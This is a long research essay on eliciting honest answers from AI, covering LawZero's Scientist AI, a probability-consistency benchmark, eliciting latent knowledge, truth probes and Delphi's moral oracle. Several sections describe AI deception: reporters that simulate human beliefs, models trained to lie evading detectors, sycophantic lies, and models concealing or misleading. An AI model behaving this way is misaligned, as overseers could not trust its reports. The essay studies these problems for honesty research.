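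LawZero's practical answer is to ask the Predictor whether an action is likely to violate a stated moral principle, which it can estimate without being committed to that principle. A doctor could ask whether withholding a diagnosis would break the hospital's code on honesty, and get a useful answer if the code is clear. But somebody has to choose the code, just as the designers have to specify which outcomes count as harmful for the rule that produces "noprediction." Bengio and colleagues leave this choice to people, and say that a definition of harm that could withstand determined optimization would arguably solve the whole problem of aligning AI. They think an imperfect definition is good enough here because it affects only the safety check.

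### Who decides what counts as a statement

In the 2026 mathematics, the set of valid statements is given. In practice, the designers of the sorting program would decide which statements are valid, and the paper lists requirements for that program without supplying one. As a cautious default, the sorting program should record only that somebody said something, unless it is a measurement, a program's output or a proof.

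The published examples already stretch this rule. LawZero lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement. Though true, it is a conclusion from many studies, not a measurement or a proof. The posterior treats every factual record as certain, so if the program records a mistaken scientific conclusion as factual, the Predictor's target gives it a probability of 1, and no later evidence can lower it. Recording the conclusion as something scientists said would allow later correction. Bengio and colleagues expect occasional sorting errors and suggest data-quality checks and wider margins of uncertainty.

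Users' questions need screening too, because the Predictor covers only valid statements. In *The Scientist AI*, an overview of the project, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) use the component that generates hypotheses to identify meaningless questions. That component doesn't have to be trustworthy in their design, because the Predictor checks what it proposes. But the Predictor can only estimate whether a statement is true, so it seems poorly suited to checking whether the statement has a truth value at all.

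The system outputs "noprediction" when releasing a number would be too risky, and Bengio told 80,000 Hours that it could also reject questions on which its estimate is unreliable. A user can't learn from either kind of refusal that a question has no determinate answer, or how to reword it.

### Forecasts that affect what they predict

Scientist AI treats releasing a forecast as an intervention, an action imposed on the world from outside, which differs from learning that a forecast appeared. If you see a newspaper forecast a 90 percent chance of a bank run, you may infer that the bank was already in trouble. But if someone sets the printed figure to 90 percent regardless of the bank's condition, the figure is not evidence that the bank was in trouble, and it can change the chance of a run only by influencing readers.

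The Predictor can therefore estimate, for each possible forecast *q*, how likely a run would be if the newspaper printed *q*. The posterior gives one answer for each *q*, so each of these questions still has a single correct probability. The system should then release a self-consistent answer, which in the bank example could be 10, 60 or 90 percent. The code around the Predictor chooses which one, using rules that people wrote and can inspect.

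Bengio and colleagues allow a rule that selects the forecast with the lowest predicted chance of harm, which here would be 10 percent. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing the forecast that commits least about the future. If that means the one closest to even odds, the rule would select 60 percent and make the bank six times as likely to fail. Writing the rule down lets people argue about it before anyone uses it, but it doesn't make the choice neutral.

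If no forecast is self-consistent, the system releases one that comes as close as possible, though it may still be far from self-consistent. In the Holmes example, the best forecast is about 50 percent, and it is wrong by about 50 percentage points.

Another option in the 2025 paper is to ask what would happen if the answer had no effect on the world. This is the counterfactual answer again, with the same uses and limits. Both approaches require the machine to estimate the effects of unreleased forecasts, and Fornasiere and colleagues say that doing this accurately is an open problem.

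### Testing ordinary models for consistency

If a system can reach a probability directly or through intermediate statements, the two routes should agree. The law of total probability states the requirement. For an event *X* and a set of possibilities *z*, exactly one of which is true,

P(*X*) = Σ P(*z*) × P(*X* | *z*)

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether seven frontier models obey this law. None of them had any Scientist AI training, so the results show how today's models compare with the consistency that LawZero wants to train, but not whether LawZero can achieve it.

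One of the test items concerns a fictional textile plant. Three news sources disagree about whether it will close, and the prompt gives their track records and the accuracy of careful and careless sources. From these figures, the chance that one of the sources, a gazette, is careful is 0.258. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if the gazette is careful and a 0.374 chance if it is careless. The chance of closure should therefore be

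0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash asked for each number in a separate conversation, so a model couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. Other items involved diagnosing a fault in a machine or judging a claim made up of several smaller claims. Some prompts gave exact probabilities, and others used words such as "usually." Each model answered the same 1,590 prompts.

The measure of inconsistency is the gap in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), between the model's direct answer and the answer its other numbers imply. Near 50 percent, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. If a model got all the parts right for the textile plant but directly answered 40 percent, its gap would be about 0.41.

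Potash also asked some of the items in three wordings. If a gap changes direction with the wording, it is noise, and a user can reduce it by asking several times and averaging. Averaging won't remove an inconsistency that remains across wordings.

| Model | Average gap | Lasting gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) |
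| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) |

The average gap covers 90 items in one wording. The lasting gap comes from a smaller set of items and weights large gaps more heavily, so it can exceed the average, as it does for DeepSeek. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were off by less than 2 percentage points on average, which is good enough for many purposes. Gemini and GLM had the same average gap, but more of Gemini's gap remained when the wording changed.

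A fixed correction wouldn't help much, because a model's direct answers were too high on some items and too low on others. Longer reasoning didn't help either. The two most consistent models used about 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek used nearly 17,000. When Potash compared different wordings of the same question, the wording that led to more reasoning didn't produce more consistent answers.

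Every model was nearly consistent on the simplest items that gave exact figures. The largest gaps came from claims with several linked parts and evidence described only in words. On these, the average gap was 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. This is worrying for Scientist AI because many real questions are of this kind.

DeepSeek also made a mistake on an item about interventions, which Scientist AI needs to reason about for its forecasts. The item described 300 batteries from an older and a newer production line, and asked how likely a battery would be to keep its capacity if someone charged it slowly regardless of which line it came from. DeepSeek answered 0.6735, the success rate among batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly. The technicians had mostly chosen slow charging for the older batteries, which did better than the newer ones when charged slowly, so the correct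 figure was lower, at 0.605. DeepSeek gave every number needed to calculate this, but didn't use them in its direct answer.

A large gap is a useful warning that an answer may be wrong. In every model, larger gaps went with larger errors, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. This is partly automatic, because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. But the gap doesn't show which answer to trust. When the two answers differed widely, the one built from parts was closer to the truth 64 percent of the time for Gemini and 28 percent of the time for Haiku.

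These findings apply most directly to LawZero's short-term plan to adapt existing language models as safety checks while it develops a Predictor trained from scratch. The estimates of lasting gaps are rough, because they are based on 83 comparisons from 57 items, and Potash did not run all the models at the same reasoning setting.

Either answer about the drug could be perfectly consistent. If the theory that it cures everyone has a probability of 0.8, the law gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 for the 70-year-old patient. If that theory has a probability of 0.2, the law gives 0.2, which is equally consistent. Potash could also measure accuracy because every item had an exact correct answer. When a prompt said "usually," that answer depended on a hidden number assigned to the word, so a model that took "usually" to mean 70 percent could be marked wrong even if it reasoned correctly from that number.

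## Whether the machine has an answer to report

Much research on honest AI assumes that a capable model holds the right answer and that good training could get the model to give it. Some evidence supports this. For example, some models caught impossible engineering designs mainly when someone asked directly about the load. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) also cites evidence that models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that these estimates improve as models get larger. But a model may hold information that no known training method reliably brings out, or may contain nothing that corresponds to the question.

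### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The vault's machinery is too complicated for people to operate, so the AI chooses what to do in three steps:

1. A predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
2. A second model, trained on human judgments, rates how good each predicted video looks.
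3. The system carries out the actions with the best-looking video.

A video can still show the diamond after it is gone, because a robber may have put a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond, the predictor has to account for the picture somewhere in its calculations. If people could get that information by asking "Is the diamond still in the room?", they would reject the plan.

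The designers therefore add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions. They can train it only on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those. A "direct translator" finds what the predictor has computed about the diamond and puts it into human terms. A "human simulator" reports what a person watching the video would believe.

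In the training cases people's beliefs are correct, so the two reporters give the same answers and get the same score. But when a trick is good enough to fool people, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe. If people made some mistakes in the training answers, the human simulator would score higher than the direct translator, because it would reproduce those mistakes.

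Christiano and colleagues looked for a repair by playing a game in which one side proposes a training method and the other describes any conceivable case where it fails. One proposal was to penalize complicated reporters, since a human simulator needs a whole model of human thinking. But if the predictor's model of the world is large enough, translating it could be even more complicated than simulating a human. Another proposal was to have a person stage a theft that would fool other people and then supply the true answer. A reporter could pass that test by simulating a person who checks for every trick people know, and it would still miss a trick that no person understands. Losing this game doesn't show that a method would fail in practice, because a single far-fetched case is enough to lose. Christiano and colleagues chose such a strict standard because they feared that methods tested on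 weaker systems would stop working on stronger ones.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the problem into mathematics. They call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the one that the machine's own model of the world makes most probable. For a question about a quantity *Y*, the answer *y* is honest if

P(*Y* = *y* | what the machine observes) ≥ P(*Y* = *y*′ | what the machine observes)

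for every other possible answer *y*′. An honest answer can therefore be one that the machine rates as probably wrong. If a weather system gives rain a 40 percent chance, cloud 35 percent and sun 25 percent, its honest answer is "rain."

One paper proves two results about a machine that people train by marking its answers. If the markers make mistakes that the machine can learn to predict, every machine that earns the best possible score under all conditions gives the markers' opinion instead of its own. If the markers make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a machine that gives the markers' opinion, provided the method has no preference among machines that score equally well. This second result is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because "may" could mean a large chance or a tiny one, and real training methods favor some solutions over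 others, though nobody can yet say in advance which. The result does rule out a guarantee based on correct marking alone, so designers need some other source of evidence, such as the inside of the network.

### Questions with no counterpart inside the machine

The direct translator works only if the predictor has information that can be translated into an answer. For example, a person may think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country, while the predictor records what occupies each point in space. A short rule translates this record into the person's terms by finding the points that the diamond occupies and checking which of the three places they lie in.

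There may be no short rule for resolving other mismatches. The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues worked, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. One example in their report is an AI that uses unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread through societies to make long-range predictions, without referring to any individual's beliefs. Suppose someone asks it whether a particular voter trusts the government. The AI may be able to predict what she would tell a pollster but contain nothing that corresponds to her trust. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messier cases, in which people wouldn't recognize the machine's internal categories as concepts at all. They hoped that people who could study the machine's model directly might recognize the right correspondence, but they had no procedure for finding it.

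A missing counterpart may reflect a gap in the machine or a fault in the human concept. The voter may well trust the government, in which case the question has an answer that the machine lacks. The concept is at fault in the case of phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning things released. If one of them could ask a machine that had learned modern chemistry how much phlogiston a log contains, the machine would have no counterpart for the word because there is no such substance. The useful reply would say that phlogiston does not exist. A reporter trained always to give a figure would probably give the one the chemist expected.

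Neither paper settles such cases. Christiano and colleagues consider only a "narrow" version of the problem, with straightforward questions and unmistakably wrong answers, and leave borderline cases aside. Friedl and colleagues assume that people and the machine divide the world into the same variables, and acknowledge that without this assumption it is hard even to define an honest answer. Scientist AI names its variables in ordinary language. Bengio (2025) concedes in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that this solves the problem only partly and that the variables' meanings might drift.

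### Contrast-consistent search

Some researchers try to read the answer to a question from a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a text, instead of from its output. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do this without labelling any answers as right or wrong. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be correct answers to a clear-cut question.

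1. Write out each question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (*x*⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (*x*⁻).
2. Run both texts through the model and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. This is meant to stop the method from simply detecting the last word.
4. Train a probe, a small formula that turns activations into a number *p* between 0 and 1, to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

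[*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}²

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two numbers add up to 1. A probe could make it zero by always giving 0.5, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalizes noncommittal outputs like this. If a probe gives 0.9 to "yes" and 0.2 to "no," its total loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it gives 0.5 to both, its total loss is 0.25.

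Across ten datasets and five models, the probes were right 71.2 percent of the time on average. The models' own answers were right 67.2 percent of the time, after correcting for their tendency to favor one reply. Probes trained on the correct answers reached 83.7 percent, so the activations contained much information that the method missed. The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true." Burns and colleagues used whichever labeling scored higher, so no probe could score below 50 percent.

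Burns and colleagues also tried to make the models answer wrongly by starting each prompt with several wrongly answered questions. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the probe's rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. The model may have "known" the right answers while giving wrong ones, or the extra text may just have confused it, since they found that starting with correctly answered questions had a similar effect.

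The confidence loss builds the oracle framing into the method. Burns and colleagues describe it as the requirement that every statement be either true or false, and they limit the method to questions with well-defined answers. If a model's activations reflected the fact that "suit" has no exact boundary, a probe might give 0.5 to both answers about Zelensky's outfit. Its loss would then be 0.25, the highest possible for a consistent probe, and training would push it toward a firm yes or no.

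### What else a probe can find

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that many things other than knowledge satisfy this loss. For any feature that a question either has or lacks, such as containing an even number of words, let *h* be 1 if the question has it and 0 if it doesn't. Let the probe assign *h* to "yes" and 1 − *h* to "no." The two numbers always add up to 1, and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero.

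The proof shows that such probes are possible, not that training will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. They asked a model whether movie reviews were positive and ended each prompt with a random word, either "Banana" or "Shed." The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, while many of the probes perfectly distinguished prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed." In another experiment, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may only have detected whether the word for her opinion matched the answer in the prompt. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), which proposes a fix, explains that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the texts, and that the next most prominent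 difference need not be knowledge.

Farquhar and colleagues suspect that stricter consistency tests would have the same weakness. A model can predict internet text better if it represents what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of those sets of beliefs may be consistent too. A probe could then find the opinions of a simulated person, which is the same problem as the human simulator.

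Probes trained on statements that people have labeled true or false did well in those experiments, but Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that they fail in other ways. Their probes of Meta's LLaMA 30b correctly classified 81 to 83 percent of scientific statements but only 37 to 41 percent of negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun," which is worse than guessing. When they added the original statements and hundreds of negated sentences on another subject to the training data, accuracy on the negated versions rose only to between 53 and 60 percent. Contrast-consistent search did no better, at 50 to 57 percent, usually because the probe had learned which sentence contained the negation.

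Levinstein and Herrmann also doubt that better training data would solve the problem. People can label only statements whose truth they agree on, which excludes "France is hexagonal" and most claims about the minimum wage. Among the remaining statements, the true ones may all be commonly believed, so a probe could learn to detect "true and commonly believed" instead of "true". Even an accurate probe may not be detecting the model's beliefs. If your uncle is always wrong about the stock market, you can make good forecasts by reversing his advice, but those forecasts aren't what he believes. Information counts as the model's belief only if the model itself uses it.

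### Newer probes and honesty training

Later work explains some of these failures. Probes are often scored by the chance that they rate a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 means they rate every false statement above every true one. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on simple statements were nearly perfect on those statements from the fourth layer of the network onward. On negated statements, the same probes scored about 0 in layers 4 to 10, then did well in the middle layers. A probe's accuracy therefore depends heavily on the layer, but this can't fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results, since they used layers near the end.

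*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one of five types of truth worked well on the other four. The probes missed sycophantic lies, which a model tells to please the user. Probes transferred much better between sycophancy and the other types in models that had not yet been trained to act as chat assistants. This is discouraging because telling people what they want to hear is close to what a human simulator does.

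Probes also do worse when a model has been trained to lie than when it is prompted to. *Did you lie* describes 13 models trained to lie and checks their written reasoning for evidence that they believed the opposite of what they said. Detectors worked better on more capable models when the lying was prompted, but every detector based on activations or output probabilities became much less accurate when the lying came from training. A detector of false statements may also be the wrong tool, since *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some open models reliably mislead people without stating anything false.

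The best evidence that training can release hidden answers comes from models that developers trained to conceal facts. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studies Qwen3 models, which hold correct information about sensitive topics but give false or evasive answers. The most effective ways to get the facts out included fine-tuning the models for honesty, showing them examples, and writing the first words of their replies. The best techniques also worked on larger open models. But the researchers could judge each technique by checking the answers against facts they already knew, which is not possible when the question is whether the diamond is still in the vault.

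Evaluation-conditioned training is an attempt to deal with that. Developers train a model under evaluators of varying quality, telling it which kind it faces, and later ask it to answer as if for an ideal one. This works only if the model generalizes correctly to an evaluator that nobody could supply in training. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (November 2026) still describes transferring probes from one dataset to another as a challenge.

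### Predicting many choices from one number

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single number could account for what a model does, without looking at its activations. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. Each case came with 16 separate prompts, three asking how probable something was and 13 asking for a decision.

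Many of the prompts posed the same decision in different words. One had the model act if the probability was above one third. Another made missing a real case twice as bad as a false alarm, and a third offered a bet that would win two points or lose one. Acting in the second case and taking the bet in the third are also worthwhile only if the probability is above one third, so all three prompts call for the same decision.

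Smolin and Wilder inferred a number *z* between 0 and 1 from some of a model's replies and used it to predict the others. Their formula for a yes-or-no decision was

ln(P(act) / (1 − P(act))) = *a* + *b* × ln(*z* / (1 − *z*))

with *b* greater than zero, so that a higher *z* always makes acting more likely. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly 80 to 95 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. Weaker models were much less predictable, and often demanded better odds when the prompt described the choice as a bet. In the best models, simply asking for a probability gave over 90 percent of the predictive power of all the other replies combined.

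This is good evidence that strong models have something like an answer to report, and that asking is a reasonable way to get it. But it doesn't show whose answer that is. A machine that based every reply on its estimate of what a typical doctor would think could pass the test just as well, because one number would still predict all 16 replies.

The answer may also not exist until the model starts to reason. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 12b and DeepSeek 3.2, reason about the same case five times, and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers to a case came from which piece of reasoning they followed. The results also suggest that the network fixes part of the answer in advance, since answers based on one piece of reasoning helped to predict answers based on another. But where two runs of the same model reach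 different conclusions by chance, the network did not contain a single conclusion that anyone could have extracted beforehand.

### Whether models have beliefs

Some critics deny that a language model has any answer of its own. In 2021 Emily Bender and colleagues called such a model a "stochastic parrot," which strings words together by probability without reference to meaning. Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model contains knowledge only in the way an encyclopedia does, and that nobody literally thinks Wikipedia believes Burundi is south of Rwanda. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) adds that a system trained to predict pieces of text has at most beliefs about which pieces go together, not about what the words mean.

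If these critics are right, a model has no sincere answer for honesty training to elicit. People could still use its output, much as they use a thermometer, but they should trust it only as far as its record on similar questions justifies. Asking the model whether it is sure would help only if its replies to that question had also proved reliable.

Levinstein and Herrmann reply that a system's goal doesn't determine what it needs to achieve that goal. An investor who cares only about profit still needs beliefs about companies, and a system that only predicts words may predict them better by keeping track of what is true. Goldstein and Levinstein also reject the objection that models merely memorize and take shortcuts. These replies show that a language model could have beliefs, but Levinstein and Herrmann say that whether any model does is largely an experimental question.

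*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), by the same two philosophers, proposes four tests for an internal representation of belief. It should be accurate and coherent, it should work the same way across subjects, and the model should use it. Contrast-consistent search tested for only a small part of coherence. Anyone who accepts these tests should treat a model's stated answer as one piece of evidence and compare it with what researchers find inside the model. A model can meet the tests to varying degrees, so it might have something close to beliefs about geography and nothing similar about medicine.

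Interpretationists think a system has a belief if treating it as a rational believer predicts its actions well enough, so there is no need to look inside it. On this view, Smolin and Wilder's results are direct evidence that the strongest models have beliefs. In practice, this means asking a model a question in several ways and comparing its answers with its choices. The beliefs may belong to a single conversation, or to a character the model is playing, rather than to the model as a whole. Smolin and Wilder accept that a skeptic could agree with all their figures and still deny that the models believe anything.

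Farquhar and colleagues set the dispute aside. They care that something in the network produces consistently successful predictions and that people would like access to it. That is enough in the diamond example, because the predictor can't get the video right without taking account of the theft, but it isn't enough when no prediction depends on the answer. For example, a model could predict exactly which newspapers would call Zelensky's outfit a suit and contain nothing further about whether it was one.

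## Moral, vague and contested questions

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, launched Delphi, a website that answered moral questions and was named after the best-known oracle of ancient Greece. A visitor who typed "ignoring a phone call from my friend" got the reply "it's rude," and adding "during the working hours" changed the reply to "it's okay." People entered more than four million queries, and Delphi returned a short verdict on each, including questions that people have disagreed about for centuries and that may have no determinate answer.

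### How opinions became verdicts

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues built the oracle Delphi from the Commonsense Norm Bank, their collection of 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). The judgments came from crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. Most of the situations came from sources such as the advice column Dear Abby and the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?". The crowdworkers wrote rules of thumb about them, for example that running the blender at 5 a.m. is rude.

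1. The team split each rule into an action, "running the blender at 5am," and a judgment, "it's rude." The action became the question and the judgment became the answer.
2. Each answer also carried one of three labels: good, bad or discretionary, meaning that the choice is up to the person.
3. A program produced more examples by rewording. It turned statements into questions and reversed some rules, so that "it is rude to protect the feelings of others" received the answer "no, it is kind."
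4. The team trained a language model with 11 billion parameters to produce the label and the wording of the answer.

One of the four datasets behind the collection deliberately left out divisive subjects such as mercy killing and capital punishment. The crowdworkers were also a narrow group. In the journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe them as primarily educated, white and American.

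Delphi's headline accuracy of 92.8 percent is roughly the share of its written answers that a majority of three crowdworkers found plausible, so it measures agreement with people like those who supplied the data. On the three labels, Delphi was right 80.4 percent of the time. This rose to 93.5 percent when Jiang and colleagues merged "good" with "discretionary," so about two thirds of its labeling errors were confusions between those two. Jiang and colleagues point out that the line between them is often unclear, as with eating apples. But "discretionary" was the only label that left a decision to the person asking, and it was the one Delphi applied least reliably.

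### Changing the wording

Delphi's answers often reflected details that change a moral judgment. The team created 259 test situations by adding circumstances to simple actions. Delphi was right on 88.7 percent of them, compared with 75.4 percent for the best version of GPT-3. For example, Delphi classed killing a bear to save a child as acceptable, but killing one to please a child as unacceptable.

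Other details changed its answers for no good reason. Practicing the drums was "okay" at 12:00 and 12:15 p.m. but "rude" at 12:30. Genocide was "okay" if it created jobs. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children was "okay," while $15 billion was "wasteful." The website added a disclaimer within days of its launch.

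In a more systematic test, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, which gave 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property." Delphi rejected 1.3 percent of them, or about 105. When they changed "have the right" to "should have the right," it rejected only 0.2 percent. They suggest that the first wording led Delphi to describe the world as it is, and the second an ideal world.

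If so, the two wordings were different questions, and "have the right" can refer to the law or to morality. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, find the same problem in "should I do my homework?", which can be about what you want, what would serve your goals or what the rules require. They also note that Delphi answered "it's bad" about drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is unwise but hardly immoral. Careful wording could fix these cases but not the drums, since nobody thinks a quarter of an hour around midday matters.

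The journal version describes a partial repair, a second program that breaks a situation into parts and collects Delphi's judgments of the parts and of several paraphrases. It adds judgments from ten moral rules by the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill," then looks for the verdict most consistent with the whole set. This improved accuracy by 3.7 percent on morally charged questions that visitors had used to trip Delphi up, and reduced it by 2.0 percent on ordinary ones. The method makes the answers more consistent, but they still depend on someone's choice of moral rules.

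### The average opinion and the right answer

Talat and colleagues object to extracting moral answers from a crowd at all. They cite a contest that Francis Galton reported in 1907, in which the average guess of an ox's weight was very close to the true weight. They call it a category error to treat morality the same way, because a moral question, unlike the ox's weight, has no single answer that anyone can check.

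Jiang and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper that a believer in objective moral truth could see the matter differently. Averaging many moral judgments might bring us closer to the truth, just as averaging guesses does for the number of marbles in a jar. A little algebra shows what this would require. Suppose there is a true value *T*, and person *i* gives the judgment

*T* + *b* + *e*ᵢ

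where *b* is an error that everyone shares and *e*ᵢ is that person's own error. Over a large crowd the personal errors cancel out, and the average approaches *T* + *b*. For the ox, *b* was close to zero, which people confirmed by weighing the animal. In morality, *b* may be large. Talat and colleagues give the example of hostility to Roma people, which the majority holds in some parts of Europe. Asking more people there wouldn't reduce that error, and no scale exists to measure it. If there is no true value at all, the average will still come out as a number.

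The other main dispute is whether Delphi's answers only described moral opinions or also told people what to do. Its builders, Jiang and colleagues, called it a model of descriptive ethics, the study of what people believe about right and wrong. Talat and colleagues reply that a system that outputs moral judgments can't avoid prescribing, since "it's wrong" tells people what not to do. Jiang and colleagues respond by pointing to the World Values Survey, which has reported moral opinions around the world since 1981 without endorsing them.

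The comparison with a survey fits what Delphi's builders intended but not what the website showed. A survey reports what percentage of people in a given country consider something wrong. Delphi answered "it's wrong," with no percentage or country. An answer such as "Most of the American crowdworkers we asked would call this rude" would have been a fairly reliable description of those workers' views.

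Talat and colleagues also doubt that conflicting opinions can produce a coherent moral system. Delphi's builders have the better argument here, because moral philosophers routinely start from conflicting intuitions and revise them, along with their general principles, until the two fit. John Rawls called this method reflective equilibrium. But Delphi didn't complete that process, as Jiang and colleagues accept. Visitors also couldn't argue with Delphi, and Talat and colleagues consider argument essential because it is how societies came to reject slavery. The journal version states that Delphi "certainly is not ready" to guide people's everyday moral decisions.

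### What a correct moral answer would be

Delphi's builders took no position on whether moral claims can be objectively true. That question is harder to avoid for an oracle that must return correct answers, because each position calls for a different output when someone asks, for example, whether it is wrong to eat meat.

Moral realists hold that the answer is a fact that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. If they are right, the oracle should say yes or no. As with the continuum hypothesis, it should also give reasons, since people can't check a verdict without them. According to J. L. Mackie's error theory, people who make moral claims are trying to state such facts, but there are none. On that view, the question has a false presupposition, and the oracle should treat it as it would the chemist's question about phlogiston.

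Expressivists hold that "eating meat is wrong" mainly expresses an attitude, such as disapproval. If they are right, the oracle has no independent fact to look up, and a plain "yes" would express disapproval on somebody's behalf, presumably its builders'. The oracle could still report who disapproves and why, or point out a conflict in the questioner's attitudes, for example if she opposes cruelty to animals but buys meat from factory farms. Some expressivists, including Simon Blackburn, call moral claims true, because they think "it is true that cruelty is wrong" expresses the same attitude as "cruelty is wrong." So even if people call moral claims true or false, there may be no independent moral fact for a machine to discover.

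Relativists think that whether eating meat is wrong depends on a moral standard. In the simplest version of this view, the question is incomplete because it doesn't name a standard, and the oracle should supply one. It could answer that Jain teaching forbids eating meat and that Catholic teaching generally permits it. Both statements are true, and anyone can check them. But this answer seems to leave out the disagreement. If the Jain only means "forbidden by Jain standards" and the Catholic only means "permitted by Catholic standards," they aren't contradicting each other, although they think they are.

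Max Kölbel's "Faultless Disagreement" (2004) tries to explain how two people can disagree without either being mistaken. One person believes exactly what the other denies, and each belief is true from the believer's own perspective. In *Assessment Sensitivity* (2014), John MacFarlane develops a theory in which the truth of some claims depends on the standards of the person assessing them, who may not be the speaker. If moral claims work like this, a single published answer could be true as assessed by the Jain and false as assessed by the Catholic, without either having misread it. The oracle would have to answer each person by that person's standards or stop giving one-word answers. Answering by each person's standards comes close to telling people what they want to hear, although people often want to do things that their own standards rule out.

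### Where a vague word stops applying

The drums raise a separate problem. Hardly anyone minds them at noon, but nearly everyone does at 3 a.m. A single minute never seems to make the difference between an acceptable time and one that is too late. But if it never does, we can move forward from noon one minute at a time and conclude that 3 a.m. is acceptable too. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, from the Greek word for a heap, because the original version removes one grain at a time from a heap of sand.

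Timothy Williamson's *Vagueness* (1994) argues that there is a last acceptable minute and that we can't know which it is. How people use the words "too late" fixes the boundary in a way too complicated for anyone to trace, and slightly different usage would have moved it. Someone who correctly guessed 10:47 p.m. would have made the same guess if the boundary had been at 10:46, so the guess wouldn't be knowledge. On this view, "I don't know" is the correct reply to a question about a borderline time, because there is an answer that the speaker doesn't know. A machine that could trace the effect of everyone's usage might name the minute, but nobody could check its answer.

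The main alternative is that borderline cases have no answer. In Kit Fine's 1975 version, a claim is true if every acceptable way of making the vague word precise makes it true, false if every one makes it false, and otherwise neither. This resembles the strictest form of the rule for the tap-water question. If the acceptable cutoffs for "too late" run from 10 p.m. to midnight, then "11 p.m. is too late" is neither true nor false, and the oracle should reply that 11 p.m. is a borderline case.

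Oddly, this theory implies that the oracle should answer "yes" when asked whether there is a last acceptable minute, because every acceptable cutoff sets one, even though no particular minute is the correct answer to "which one?" The word "borderline" is also vague, so deciding when to start using it raises the same problem again.

The two theories lead to much the same advice for someone with a drum kit. Drumming is fine at ten but not at midnight, and people disagree about the time between. A landlord who bans drumming after 10 p.m. has replaced the vague question with a precise one. The market on Zelensky's suit also needed a precise question.

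### How much disagreement is error

If disagreement came only from carelessness, an answer key based on majority votes would approximate the truth well. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), tested that assumption on a task with no moral content. People read two sentences and moved a slider to show how likely the second was to be true if the first was. After removing unreliable raters, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had 496 sentence pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

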